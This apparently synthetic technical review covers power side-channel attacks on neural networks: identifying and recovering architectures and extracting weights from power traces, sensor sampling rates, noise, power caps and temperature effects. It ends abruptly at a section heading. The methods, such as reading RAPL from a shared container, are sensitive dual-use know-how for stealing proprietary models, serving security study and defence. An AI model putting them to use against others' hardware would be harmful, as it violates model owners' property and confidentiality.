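# Limits of power side-channel attacks on neural networks: measurement noise, hardware variation and transfer across devices

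## What can a power trace reveal about a neural network?

A power side channel leaks information about a computation through the electrical power the hardware draws. A processor uses more electricity when it works hard than when it waits, and the pattern of working and waiting depends on the program. If the program is a neural network, someone who can measure the power may learn something about the network without opening the file that holds it. Companies that sell devices containing trained networks, or rent out machines to run them, have reason to care because a good network costs a lot to produce and its owner often keeps the details secret.

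A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms an array of numbers and passes the result on. The types, sizes and order of the layers are its architecture. Training then sets the network's parameters, which are mostly multipliers called weights. A power trace is a series of power readings taken while the network runs.

Cryptographers developed the method first. Kocher (1998), in a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, announced three related attacks on smart cards and wrote that all of the many cards tested were vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, reported extracting secret keys from almost 50 products. About twenty years later, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, applied the idea to neural networks. They measured the power of a chip running an image-recognition network and rebuilt the images it was processing,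 in what they believed to be the first power attack on a neural accelerator. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of a small network, but that result belongs under electromagnetic measurement, as the title of the 2019 USENIX Security version indicates. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*, used power to tell six well-known networks apart on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) still lists graphics processors (GPUs) and FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure, among the vulnerable platforms.

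### Why power varies with computation

A digital chip consists of a very large number of transistors, which act as switches. Moving charge on or off a transistor's gate takes current, so every change of state costs a little energy. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual expression for this dynamic power:

P = α · C · V² · f

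Here C is the capacitance the circuit has to charge, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the activity factor, the fraction of the time that the transistors spend switching. When voltage and frequency are constant, α is the term that changes from one computation to the next. The circuit also draws static power, which is the leakage current multiplied by the supply voltage. This current flows whether or not anything switches, so static power mostly raises the whole trace without changing its shape.

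Power readings contain information about both the operations a chip performs and the data it processes (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*). The operations have a much larger effect. In the 1999 experiments on smart cards, the 16 rounds of the DES cipher were visible to the eye in a single trace. The effect of one bit of data was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary spread of the readings at that instant, and Kocher and colleagues used 10,000 traces to detect it. A neural network's architecture determines which operations run, while its weights are data. This explains much of why some of the attacks below are harder than others.

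### The trace of a small network

Layers differ in how much arithmetic they need, and Xiang and colleagues give formulas for counting it. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, its kernels, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the input has C channels of L by W values, and the layer has N kernels of F by F that move S positions at a time, the number of multiplications is

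L · W · N · C · F² / S²

with an equal number of additions. A pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each small window, needs C · L · W · F² / S² comparisons. A fully connected layer with X inputs and Y outputs needs X · Y multiplications. An activation function, a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative numbers by zero, costs an amount proportional to the number of values.

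The table below shows how long each layer would take in an example network that sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 kernels of 3 by 3, each followed by an activation and a 2 by 2 pooling step, and then one fully connected layer. The durations come from the formulas and assume a slow processor that finishes 100 million operations a second, one after another, where a multiplication with its addition counts as one operation. The last two columns give the number of power readings that would fall within each layer at 400 a second, the rate in the Raspberry Pi experiment, and at 5 million a second, a rate that Kocher and colleagues use as an example.

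| Layer | Operations | Duration | Readings at 400 Hz | Readings at 5 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 442,368 | 4.4 ms | 1.8 | 22,118 |
| Activation 1 | 16,384 | 0.16 ms | 0.07 | 819 |
| Pooling 1 | 16,384 | 0.16 ms | 0.07 | 819 |
| Convolution 2 | 1,179,648 | 11.8 ms | 4.7 | 58,982 |
| Activation 2 | 8,192 | 0.08 ms | 0.03 | 410 |
| Pooling 2 | 8,192 | 0.08 ms | 0.03 | 410 |
| Fully connected | 20,480 | 0.20 ms | 0.08 | 1,024 |

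At the fast rate, the trace starts at the idle level and jumps when the first convolution begins. Power stays high for about four milliseconds while the multipliers are busy, then dips briefly while the processor mostly moves and compares numbers. The second convolution produces another plateau, nearly three times as long. The fully connected layer produces a different pattern, which the operation count alone does not explain. Each of the 432 weights in the first convolution is used in 1,024 multiplications, so the processor can fetch it once and reuse it, whereas each of the 20,480 weights in the fully connected layer is used in only one. The arithmetic units therefore spend more time waiting for memory in the fully connected layer, and that part of the trace is probably lower and longer than the table suggests. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through power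 and electromagnetic measurements, also attributes the distinctive patterns of layer types to differences in how layers access data.

Xiang and colleagues label their formulas as power, but strictly the formulas give energy, because they multiply a number of operations by the energy each one uses. That energy corresponds to the area under one stretch of the trace. The height of the trace depends on how quickly the hardware performs the operations.

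The whole pattern repeats with each new image. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, 24 images passing through the network AlexNet produced 24 peaks. Traces from real hardware are often harder to read than those from the imagined processor. GPUs and FPGAs do many things at once, and Horváth and colleagues warn that simply counting the layers in a trace often fails on such chips.

### Three goals, and how fine a measurement each needs

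Architecture identification means deciding which network, from a list of candidates, produced a trace. It requires the least from the measuring equipment. Xiang and colleagues reduced the 400 Hz readings for each group of five images to a mean, a median and a measure of spread. These statistics contain no information about the order of the layers, but they were still enough to distinguish the six networks. Having a list makes the task much easier, because the attacker only has to find some difference between six known networks and need not understand what causes it.

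Architecture recovery means reconstructing the order, types and sizes of the layers without a list of candidate networks. The attacker has to locate the boundaries between layers and needs at least a few readings within each layer. At 400 Hz, the fully connected layer in the table would usually start and finish between two readings, so the trace would not show it separately. The sampling rate needed depends on how long the layers last, so a large network on a slow machine is easier to attack than a small network on a fast one. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes how DeepTheft, an attack on networks that run on rented servers, recovered layer sizes at low sampling rates. The dependence on layer duration helps to explain how this was possible.

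Even exact layer boundaries would not fully determine the architecture. The amount of computation in a convolution depends on a product that includes the numbers of input channels and kernels, so halving one and doubling the other leaves it unchanged. Horváth and colleagues compared electromagnetic traces for 1 by 4 and 2 by 2 kernels on a 224 by 224 image. By their formula, the numbers of multiplications differ by less than half a percent, and the traces looked almost alike apart from a slight difference in timing. Attackers resolve such ambiguities by assuming that kernels are square, that they move one or two positions at a time, and that each layer's output fits the next layer's input. These assumptions are reasonable for popular networks, but they mean that "recovery" in this literature nearly always involves searching a restricted family of architectures, and a network outside that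 family may be identified incorrectly.

Weight extraction, the recovery of a trained network's numerical parameters, depends on how the data being processed affects power. Xiang and colleagues note that a weight's value hardly changes the power unless that value is zero. They claim to estimate parameters, but their classifier picks out one of four levels of sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. An attacker who already has copies of the likely pre-trained networks can use the sparsity level to choose among them, which is a form of identification. Actual extraction usually relies on correlation power analysis (CPA), which tests guesses of a secret value by correlating the leakage predicted from each guess with the measured traces. CPA needs readings fine enough to isolate the moment when a particular weight enters the sum, many repetitions and, according to Horváth and colleagues, prior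 knowledge of the architecture and the inputs.

Wei and colleagues sampled at 2.5 billion readings a second to estimate the power in each clock cycle of a run that lasted about 70 microseconds. Some 35 such runs would fit between two readings at 400 Hz. They were trying to recover the input image, but recovering weights places similar demands on the equipment because the same multiplications involve both inputs and weights. Repeating a computation can sometimes make up for slow sampling. Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack by Zhang and others that runs one activation function many times, reads the processor's built-in energy counter, and infers the weights from the small difference in energy between positive and negative inputs.

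Some attacks have other aims. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about the prompts and output of language models on local devices, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) is about determining whether a given example was in a network's training data.

### Where the power is measured, and who can get there

The classic method is to put a small resistor, known as a shunt, in series with the chip's power input and record the voltage across it. Dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. An oscilloscope can take readings far faster than most chips' clocks run, but the signal may still be poor. In the setup of Wei and colleagues, the raw voltage was only a few millivolts, about the level of the noise, and electrical storage in the supply wiring blended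 neighbouring clock cycles. The attacker or an accomplice needs physical access to the board. Wei and colleagues assume an insider, someone on the team that designed the accelerator or at the company that hosts it. The owner of an ordinary product sold in shops already has the necessary access.

An electromagnetic probe is an antenna that picks up the fields that changing currents produce. The attacker has to get close to the chip but does not have to cut into the circuit. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. *Kraken* (2026) uses such a probe to target the weights of networks on a GPU, both close to the chip and from farther away. A small probe can respond mainly to one region of a chip, whereas a shunt measures the current to everything on its supply line, so a successful probe attack does not prove that a power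 measurement would have worked.

Many processors also measure their own power use. Intel and AMD chips report energy use through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). NVIDIA's GPUs report power draw through a software library, NVML, and through nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that comes with the driver. An attacker can read these without equipment or physical access, but must be able to run a program on the same machine with permission to read the sensor. Some systems reserve RAPL readings for administrators. These sensors provide far fewer readings than an oscilloscope, and a reading may be an average over a period, called the averaging window, in which several layers run.

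A customer who rents part of an FPGA in a shared data centre can build a circuit whose timing shifts with the supply voltage, and use it to detect another customer's activity on the same chip. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a case in which researchers recovered input images from a simple network this way.

### The steps of a profiled attack

Most attempts to identify or recover an architecture are profiled attacks, in which the attacker first trains a classifier on labelled traces from hardware they control, called the profiling device. The machine under attack is called the target device.

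1. On the profiling device, the attacker runs networks whose details they know and records many traces of each. Every trace gets a label: the name of the network, or, for architecture recovery, the type of layer running at each moment.
2. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the label from the trace. Xiang and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard method that draws boundaries between groups of points, on their three summary numbers.
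3. The attacker records the target device while it runs the unknown network.
4. The classifier assigns labels to the new trace. DeepTheft does this in two stages, as Sanjaya and colleagues describe it: one model cuts the trace into layers, and further models estimate the size and settings of each.

The last step depends on the target behaving like the profiling device. Transfer is how well a classifier trained on the profiling device works on the target. Horváth and colleagues assume throughout their survey that attackers have a profiling device "identical to the device under attack". An attacker can buy the same model of board, but may not know which driver or software version the target runs, and two chips from one production line are not physically identical. Xiang and colleagues collected one set of traces on a Raspberry Pi, trained on a random four fifths of it and tested on the remaining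 fifth, so their result does not measure transfer to a second board.

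## How accurate are the attacks on the machine they were trained on?

Xiang and colleagues reached an accuracy of up to 96.5% on their single Raspberry Pi, according to *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021). The headline scores in later experiments on GPUs and server processors also came from profiling and attacking the same machine. This is the easiest case for an attacker, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what an attacker would achieve in the field.

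### Picking a network from a list

Arefin and Serwadda moved the attack to a Windows desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 2060 GPU. They assume the attacker has bought a program, such as one for analysing video, that contains a secret network. The attacker cannot read the code but can run the program as often as they like, choose the images it processes, and shut down other programs that would disturb the readings. GPU-Z, a Windows monitoring tool, recorded six power measurements 100 times a second, including those for the whole graphics card, the GPU chip and the card's memory.

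The candidates were ten well-known convolutional networks, from SqueezeNet with 1.2 million parameters to VGG11 with 138 million. For each image, Arefin and Serwadda reduced the readings to summary statistics, such as their variance and the number of readings above the mean. They trained classifiers on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. In the simplest scenario, the attacker has traces of all ten networks and knows that the program contains one of them. The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It picked the right network 82.81% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

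That result came from 100 assorted images. With 50 pictures of cats and 50 of dogs, accuracy fell to 73.57%. Arefin and Serwadda suspect that varied images produce more varied power patterns, which help the classifier to generalise, but the evidence for this is weak. DenseNet121 and DPN131 were among the hardest networks to recognise when the images were cats and dogs, and among the easiest when they were assorted. If each image produced one trace, the test set held only about 30 traces per network, so some of these changes in accuracy may be due to chance. The differences in power were also small, with all ten networks drawing between roughly 24.5 and 27 watts through the card's eight-pin connector.

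The program's owner may have modified a well-known network, and the attacker might have only the original. To test this case, Arefin and Serwadda trained a classifier on seven original networks and used it to assign 32 published variants to the right family. It was right 42% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The list of variants appears to include the originals, such as VGG11 and ResNet18. If those were in the test, accuracy on unfamiliar variants was probably lower than 42%.

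Giving the attacker traces of all 32 variants raised accuracy to 64.17%, even though the classifier had to name the exact variant and not just its family. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. For this attack, having traces of the target network mattered more than having fewer possible answers. The classifier recognised five variants every time, but recognised Inception v3 only 25% of the time and DenseNet169 32%.

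Electromagnetic measurement produced a much higher identification score. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) distinguished 15 networks with 99% accuracy on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running neural networks inside other equipment. They scanned the chip to find a good position for the probe, set the GPU clock to a slow 76 MHz and took a billion readings a second. A signal from the board triggered the oscilloscope just before each run.

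Every architecture had eight copies, each with different random weights. Five copies of each supplied the 15,000 traces for training and validation, and the other three supplied 900 test traces. Since the test copies had new weights, the classifier must have learned to recognise the architectures rather than particular sets of weights. All the traces came from one physical device.

Much of the useful information was the running time. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns, but the larger ones took longer. NASNetMobile and EfficientNetB4 took about the same time, but the signal from NASNetMobile kept dropping almost to zero. These differences were visible to the eye after Horváth and colleagues averaged the signal over windows of 1,000 readings, so identification probably needed far fewer than a billion readings a second. They describe their near-perfect score as unsurprising, and it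 probably reflects the differences among the 15 networks more than the probe's precision. GPU-Z, which takes one reading every 10 milliseconds, would have missed small differences in running time.

### Cutting a trace into layers

Architecture recovery starts with locating the layers in the trace. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, did this on GPUs with a three-dollar magnetic sensor. They held it within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. The magnetic field around a cable follows the current in it, so the readings are closely related to power but don't measure it directly. The sensor is also much faster than those built into most processors.

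The boundaries are visible because a GPU splits each operation, such as a convolution or an activation, among its cores and waits for all of them to finish before it starts the next. The current drops sharply during the wait. To make the pattern clear, the attacker submits a batch of about 64 to 96 images at the usual resolution, which keeps the cores busy long enough to produce a steady signal.

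Maia and colleagues then used a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of network that processes each point in a sequence using the points before and after it. It classified each reading as one of 12 types of operation. They trained it on signals from 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. On a Titan V GPU, it labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly, and the resulting sequence of operations was exactly right for 40 of the 64 networks.

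They scored the imperfect sequences by Levenshtein distance, the number of operations that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the recovered sequence into the true one. The normalised distance, which is this number divided by the length of the true sequence, averaged 0.118 over the 64 networks. Since 40 of them had a distance of zero, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or roughly 31 corrections for every 100 operations. The attack therefore tended either to succeed completely or to make many mistakes.

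Most of the mistakes were on short or rare operations. The classifier's F1 score was 0.994 for convolutions but only 0.588 for the sigmoid activation and 0.499 for average pooling. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds.

Further neural networks estimated each layer's settings, such as kernel size, and an optimisation program adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input. Accuracy on these settings was 96% to 97% for 1,804 convolutional layers. To test their reconstructions, Maia and colleagues trained them on a standard set of small images. The copy of ResNet-101 reached 91.91% accuracy and the original 91.58%. The copy of AlexNet reached 85.26% and the original 81.68%, which suggests that the copy was not quite the same network. Matching accuracy is therefore weaker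 evidence that an attack has recovered the network than a matching list of layers.

### Recovering layers from a thousand readings a second

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) recovered architectures through RAPL, which gave only 1,000 readings a second. The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim run their software on a rented server in separate containers, which are isolated packages that share one machine. The test machine had an Intel Xeon W-2123 processor, and the container software current at the time let the attacker read RAPL. The attack recorded two energy counters, one for the processor cores and one for the memory.

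The low sampling rate was less of a handicap because the attacker submitted batches of 64 to 256 images, which take a CPU a long time to process. Gao and colleagues give the average length of a layer in their traces as 1,024 readings, or about a second. The GPU in Maia's experiment worked so much faster that its test signals contain only about 105 readings per operation, even though it was sampled at 47 times the rate. If running time grows in proportion to batch size, a single image would leave between 4 and 16 readings for the average layer on the Xeon. The attack therefore depends heavily on large batches.

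Short layers remained a problem. In one trace, a convolutional layer took up more than half of the readings, while a fully connected layer had only one or two. Gao and colleagues dealt with this partly through the design of their classifier, which is built mainly around a U-Net, a type of network originally developed to outline objects in medical images. The U-Net compresses the trace in several steps to capture its overall shape, then expands it to label each reading. A bidirectional LSTM in the middle adds information about the order of events.

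They also changed what the classifier learns to minimise. The standard training penalty adds up the errors on individual readings, so a classifier can do well while ignoring layers that have hardly any. Gao and colleagues added a second penalty:

−(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ)

Here n is the number of layers, and P₁ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct type, averaged over all the readings in the first layer. P₂ to Pₙ are defined in the same way for the other layers. Each layer contributes one term, whether it has two readings or two thousand, so missing a short layer counts as much as missing a long one.

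Gao and colleagues also tested their classifier with a smaller training set of 500 architectures. They report Levenshtein distance accuracy, which is one minus the normalised distance, so a prediction that misses one layer of a 50-layer network scores 98%. The full classifier scored 96.23%. It scored 83.58% without the second penalty, and a bidirectional LSTM alone, built from code published by Maia and colleagues, scored 54.45%. The LSTM still labelled 89.88% of the individual readings correctly. Its Levenshtein accuracy was probably much lower because a few wrong labels in the middle of a long layer split it into several false layers, which reduces the share of correct readings only slightly but reduces Levenshtein accuracy a lot.

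### Working out the size of a layer

Once the trace is in pieces, Gao and colleagues estimate seven settings: three for convolutional layers, three for pooling layers and one for fully connected layers. Five of these have only a few plausible values. The kernels in a convolution, for example, measure 1, 3, 5 or 7 positions across, so a classifier can choose among them. The number of kernels is harder because it can take many values, and Gao and colleagues found no direct relation between it and the trace. What the trace does follow, almost in a straight line, is the total amount of computation in the layer:

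O = C · F² · N · H · W · B

As before, C is the number of input channels, F is the kernel width and N is the number of kernels. H and W are the height and width of the output, and B is the batch size. The attack estimates O from the trace. It gets the other quantities from the image size, the previous layers and the classifiers, then solves for N and rounds it to the nearest power of two.

Suppose that the first layer of a network applies 3 by 3 kernels to 128 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and leaves their height and width unchanged. Each kernel then needs 3 · 9 · 224 · 224 · 128, or about 173 million, multiplications. If the attack estimates 10 billion multiplications for the whole layer, that implies 57.7 kernels, which rounds to 64 as a power of two. Because of this rounding, the estimate for a layer with 64 kernels could be 29% too low or 41% too high and still give the right answer.

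The same rule assumes that the victim uses only certain kernel counts, so a layer with 96 kernels would come out as 128 even if the estimate of its computation were perfect. Errors can also spread between layers, because the number of input channels in one layer equals the number of kernels in the convolution before it. An attack that mistakenly doubles the kernel count of one layer will tend to halve its estimate for the next.

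The approach still worked much better than estimating the number of kernels directly. The F1 score rose from 93.28% to 98.93% with the full training set, and from 72.54% to 97.09% with only 2,500 training traces.

The full training set contained 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures, and the test set contained 5,760 traces from 1,152 architectures not used in training. Gao and colleagues generated the architectures, which had 2 to 152 layers, by altering popular VGG and ResNet networks and by combining layers at random. They ran each architecture on images of five sizes. Using a single trace each time, the attack achieved a Levenshtein distance accuracy of 99.75% and a weighted average F1 score of 99.60% across the layer settings. With only one of the two energy counters, the Levenshtein accuracy was about 98%.

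This is higher than the 88.2% that Maia's normalised distance corresponds to, but the two tasks were different. Gao and colleagues had 20 times as many training architectures, and their classifier had to distinguish only seven types of operation. Only one of those was an activation function, whereas telling several activation functions apart was one of the main difficulties for Maia and colleagues. The test of both classifiers on the same RAPL traces is a fairer comparison. It shows that DeepTheft has the better software for slow signals, but not that RAPL carries more information than the magnetic sensor.

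Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment using the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary programs could read, instead of its energy use. This software profile, which is not a power result, gave an accuracy of 99.04%, close to the RAPL figure, even though the two kinds of trace look quite different. The method seems to need a signal that changes with the workload, and it may not matter much whether that signal is power.

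*γ-Knife* (Ryu, Kim and Hur, 2024) also extracted architectures through a power side channel that software can read, without physical access or precise measuring equipment. It uses statistical measures to determine details such as filter sizes, the depth of the convolutional layers and the activation functions, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*.

### The scores side by side

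The table compares five of these experiments. "LDA" stands for Levenshtein distance accuracy, and each score is for an attack trained and tested on the same machine.

| Experiment | Hardware | Channel | Readings per second | Candidates | Score | Second device tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Raspberry Pi CPU | Power, external meter | 400 | 6 networks | Up to 96.5% accuracy | No |
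| Arefin and Serwadda | RTX 2060 GPU | Power, built-in sensors | 100 | 10 networks | 82.81% accuracy | No |
| | | | | 7 families | 42% accuracy | No |
| | | | | 32 variants | 64.17% accuracy | No |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano GPU | Electromagnetic probe | 1 billion | 15 networks | 99% accuracy | No |
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V GPU | Magnetic sensor on power cable | 47,000 | No fixed list | 88.2% LDA; 40 of 64 sequences exact | Yes |
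| Gao and colleagues | Xeon W-2123 CPU | Power, RAPL | 1,000 | No fixed list | 99.75% LDA; 99.60% F1 on layer settings | Yes |

An accuracy of 99% in picking from 15 networks and an LDA of 99.75% measure different things, so the score column does not rank the attacks. The sampling rate alone does not predict success either. The two power experiments with the highest scores both used CPUs, which run these networks slowly enough for a modest sensor to follow. The experiment with a GPU's own power sensors had the fewest readings per second and the lowest identification scores, but it also used more candidates than the Raspberry Pi experiment and different statistics. Its classifier was not used to recover layers. In this group, only the experiment with the magnetic sensor recovered a network layer by layer on a GPU.

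The networks and machines tested are also fairly old. None of the five experiments included a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, or used a GPU from the generations that now run such models in data centres. *Kraken* is more recent, but it targets weights using electromagnetic measurements, so it does not extend the results on identifying architectures from power measurements.

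## How does noise limit which networks can be told apart?

Two networks can draw different amounts of power and still be hard to tell apart, because power readings also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Each reading is a sum of three parts:

reading = signal + random error + systematic error

The signal is the power used to run the network. Random error changes from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings brings it towards zero. Systematic error shifts all the readings in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it.

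Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how long the measurement lasts. If a chip takes ten minutes to warm up, its temperature shifts every reading in a ten-second trace by almost the same amount. Across a day of traces taken at different temperatures, these shifts look random.

### Telling two networks apart

Suppose that network A draws 200 W on average and network B draws 204 W, and that measurements have a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 W. The attacker has measured both networks on the profiling device and knows that the target device runs one of them, with equal probability. The best rule is to guess B when the measurement is above 202 W, halfway between the two averages, and A otherwise.

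With a single reading, this rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Network A's average lies 2 W below the threshold, which is 0.2 standard deviations, so the chance of mistaking A for B is Q(0.2), or about 42%. Here Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than x standard deviations above its average. Network B's average is equally far above the threshold, so its error rate is the same.

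Averaging n independent readings shrinks the standard deviation of the random error from σ to σ/√n. If Δ is the gap between the two networks, each network's average is still Δ/2 from the threshold. Dividing this distance by the new standard deviation gives

error rate = Q(Δ√n / 2σ)

The error rate falls to 16% with 25 readings, about 2% with 100, and 1% with about 135. If the networks were only 1 W apart, the same error rates would require 16 times as many readings, because the required number grows with the square of σ/Δ.

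The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) combines σ and Δ in one number, the variance due to what the attacker wants to know divided by the variance due to everything else. Two equally likely networks 4 W apart have a variance of 4 W², and the noise has a variance of 100 W², so the SNR is 0.04. The error rate is then Q(√(n · SNR)).

The 2% error rate for 100 readings assumes that their errors are independent. But a background task that lasts a second affects all the readings within that second, and a sensor with a long averaging window reports overlapping values. If the errors in neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, which falls by the same factor with every further step, 100 readings are worth only five or six independent ones, and the error rate rises to nearly a third. Reading a sensor more often may therefore help much less than it would if the errors were independent.

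### A shift that averaging cannot remove

If the target's readings were all 10 W higher than the profiling device's, network A would average 210 W and network B 214 W, both above the attacker's threshold, which is still 202 W. A 5% difference in gain, the factor by which a sensor scales its readings, would cause about this much error at 200 W.

For a shift of b watts, the error rate is Q((Δ/2 − b)√n / σ) when the target runs A and Q((Δ/2 + b)√n / σ) when it runs B. The table gives their average.

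| Readings averaged | No shift | Shift of 1 W | Shift of 10 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| 10 | 26% | 27% | 50% |
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | 0.04% | 50% |

With the 10 W shift, taking more readings makes the attack slightly worse. A single noisy reading from network A sometimes falls below the threshold by chance, but the average of 100 readings almost never does. The attacker therefore guesses B almost every time and is right about half the time. With a 1 W shift, the attacker can still tell the networks apart but needs more readings. Averaging stops helping when the shift exceeds Δ/2, which is 2 W in this example, or 1% of the power.

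An attacker usually does not know the shift and may face a different one on every target. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation τ, the error rate over many targets is

Q(Δ / 2√(σ²/n + τ²))

As n grows, σ²/n approaches zero but τ² stays the same, so the error rate cannot fall below Q(Δ/2τ). This floor is 16% if τ is 2 W and 42% if τ is 10 W. In the second case, even unlimited readings with the shift are no better than one reading without it. Sensor errors and physical differences between chips can both produce such shifts, and the next two sections give their measured sizes.

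The attacker can remove a constant offset by subtracting the power of the idle machine, but this does not correct a gain error. Rescaling every trace to the same average corrects a gain error, but it also removes the difference in average power, which is the only difference between A and B in this example. After rescaling, the attacker can only tell networks apart if their traces differ in shape or duration.

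### Parallel threads and other programs

A GPU runs thousands of threads, or separate streams of instructions, at once. Much of this activity is signal for identifying an architecture, because the network determines how many threads run and for how long. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay installed NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator, on an FPGA and measured its power as it ran one, two, four and eight kernels in parallel. The kernels' power effects added up, so the height of the trace indicated how many were running.

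When an attacker extracts a single weight, the activity of the other GPU threads is mostly noise. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) also notes that, in its electromagnetic attack, the threads do not run at exactly the same times in every run. Part of this noise comes from the attacker's model of the chip being too simple. GPU threads run in groups of 32 or 64 that often work on the same weights. In *Kraken*'s electromagnetic experiments, predicting the energy of all the threads that share weights made the attack more efficient than predicting the energy of one thread, because some of what had counted as noise became part of the predicted signal.

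Other programs on the same machine also draw power, which adds noise to the traces. Gao and colleagues tested how this affects DeepTheft, their attack through RAPL, by running a web server in a third container on the same machine. On 100 random architectures, the Levenshtein distance accuracy fell from 98.13% to 94.77%. When they recorded each run three times, averaging the traces raised the accuracy to 96.68%, and taking a majority vote among the three predictions raised it to 96.91%. These methods recovered 57% and 64% of the loss, so much of the error was probably random. The server was probably not very busy, though, since they describe only a default installation and mention no visitors.

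A much heavier load reduced accuracy far more. When Gao and colleagues ran eight memory-intensive processes on the test processor, which has eight logical cores, the Levenshtein accuracy fell from 99.75% to 46.71%, and the share of correctly labelled readings fell from 99.26% to 71.28%. They argue that repeated measurements could reduce this noise too, but they do not report trying it. Averaging might help less than they expect, because competing processes probably also lengthen the execution times of the victim network's layers by varying amounts, which averaging cannot undo.

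The owner of a network can also add noise on purpose. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Dissecting the Origins of the Power Side-Channel in Deep Neural Networks*, ran random matrix multiplications on an RTX 2060 Super GPU while it classified images. Without the multiplications, their attack through nvidia-smi picked the right network from 11 candidates about 73% of the time. Increasing the maximum matrix size brought accuracy close to that of random guessing, about 9%. The owner has to pay for the extra computing time and electricity.

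An attacker with an oscilloscope can also improve the SNR by filtering out frequencies that contain mostly noise. In the NVDLA experiment, Linux tasks and memory transfers ran alongside the network, and strong noise between 5 and 20 MHz hid the pooling layers, which use little power. When Gupta and colleagues filtered the signal to keep roughly 35 to 100 MHz, the pooling layers became clear. This approach needs very fast sampling, about 2 billion readings a second in their setup. A sensor that reports 1,000 values a second cannot separate signals at these frequencies.

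### Clocks, power caps and temperature

Processors change their clock speed to save energy or avoid overheating, and a faster clock uses more power. *Optimizing performance-per-watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (Price, Clark and colleagues, 2014) reports a measured rise of about 0.14 W per megahertz on an NVIDIA K20, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a 29 MHz difference in clock speed changes average power by 4 W, which is the gap between networks A and B. This is a modest change for the K20, whose normal clock settings range from 614 to 758 MHz.

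Clock changes often follow a pattern, so an attacker cannot treat them as purely random. *FinGraV* (2024), which presents a method for measuring GPU power in fine detail, found that the first few runs of large matrix multiplications drew so much power that the GPU automatically lowered its clock. An attacker who profiles a GPU after it has settled and then records power only for the first images on the target would be comparing measurements taken under different conditions.

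A power cap can remove the difference in power draw between two networks. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran loops of single instructions on several processors and found that the way information leaked depended on what limited the chip. An AMD RX 6600 GPU reached its 100 W power limit, so it ran the demanding loops at a lower clock speed, with averages between about 2.16 and 2.5 GHz depending on the instruction. An NVIDIA RTX 3060 kept its clock at 1.905 GHz and its power draw varied instead, although the traces for integer and floating-point addition looked the same.

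A power cap that holds both networks at the same power makes Δ zero in the formula for two networks, so an attacker who uses only average power has an error rate of Q(0), or 50%, for any number of readings. But the network that would have drawn more power now takes longer to finish. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) describes how this turns a power side channel into a timing side channel. An attacker who uses the whole power trace may still see the longer running time, because power drops when the network finishes.

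A chip draws more power when it is hotter, even at the same clock speed and workload, because hot transistors leak more current. Based on the efficiency figures that Price and colleagues report, their K20 GPU drew about 151 W at 30 °C and 164 W at 90 °C while running the same program at the same clock setting. According to the curve they fitted, about 70% of the increase comes in the upper half of that range, above 60 °C. They tested one GPU more than a decade ago, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current hardware.

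According to *Energy Calculus* (2026), static power in recent data-centre GPUs rises by about 0.5% to 1% per °C, so a GPU with 50 W of static power would draw 5 to 10 W more after warming by 20 °C. Taneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in Apple's M1 chip. Running the same loop at 3.2 GHz, an M1 in a Mac Mini drew 13.7 W at 44 °C, and one in a MacBook Air on a cooling pad drew 14.8 W at 78 °C. The researchers suspect that heat caused the difference, although the two chips may not have been identical.

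Errors caused by the chip warming up are easier to deal with than most others. The attacker can run the network for several minutes before recording, or read the chip's temperature and compare only traces taken at similar temperatures. Without one of these steps, a classifier trained on traces from a warm chip may make the same mistake on every trace from a cold one.

### Different inputs

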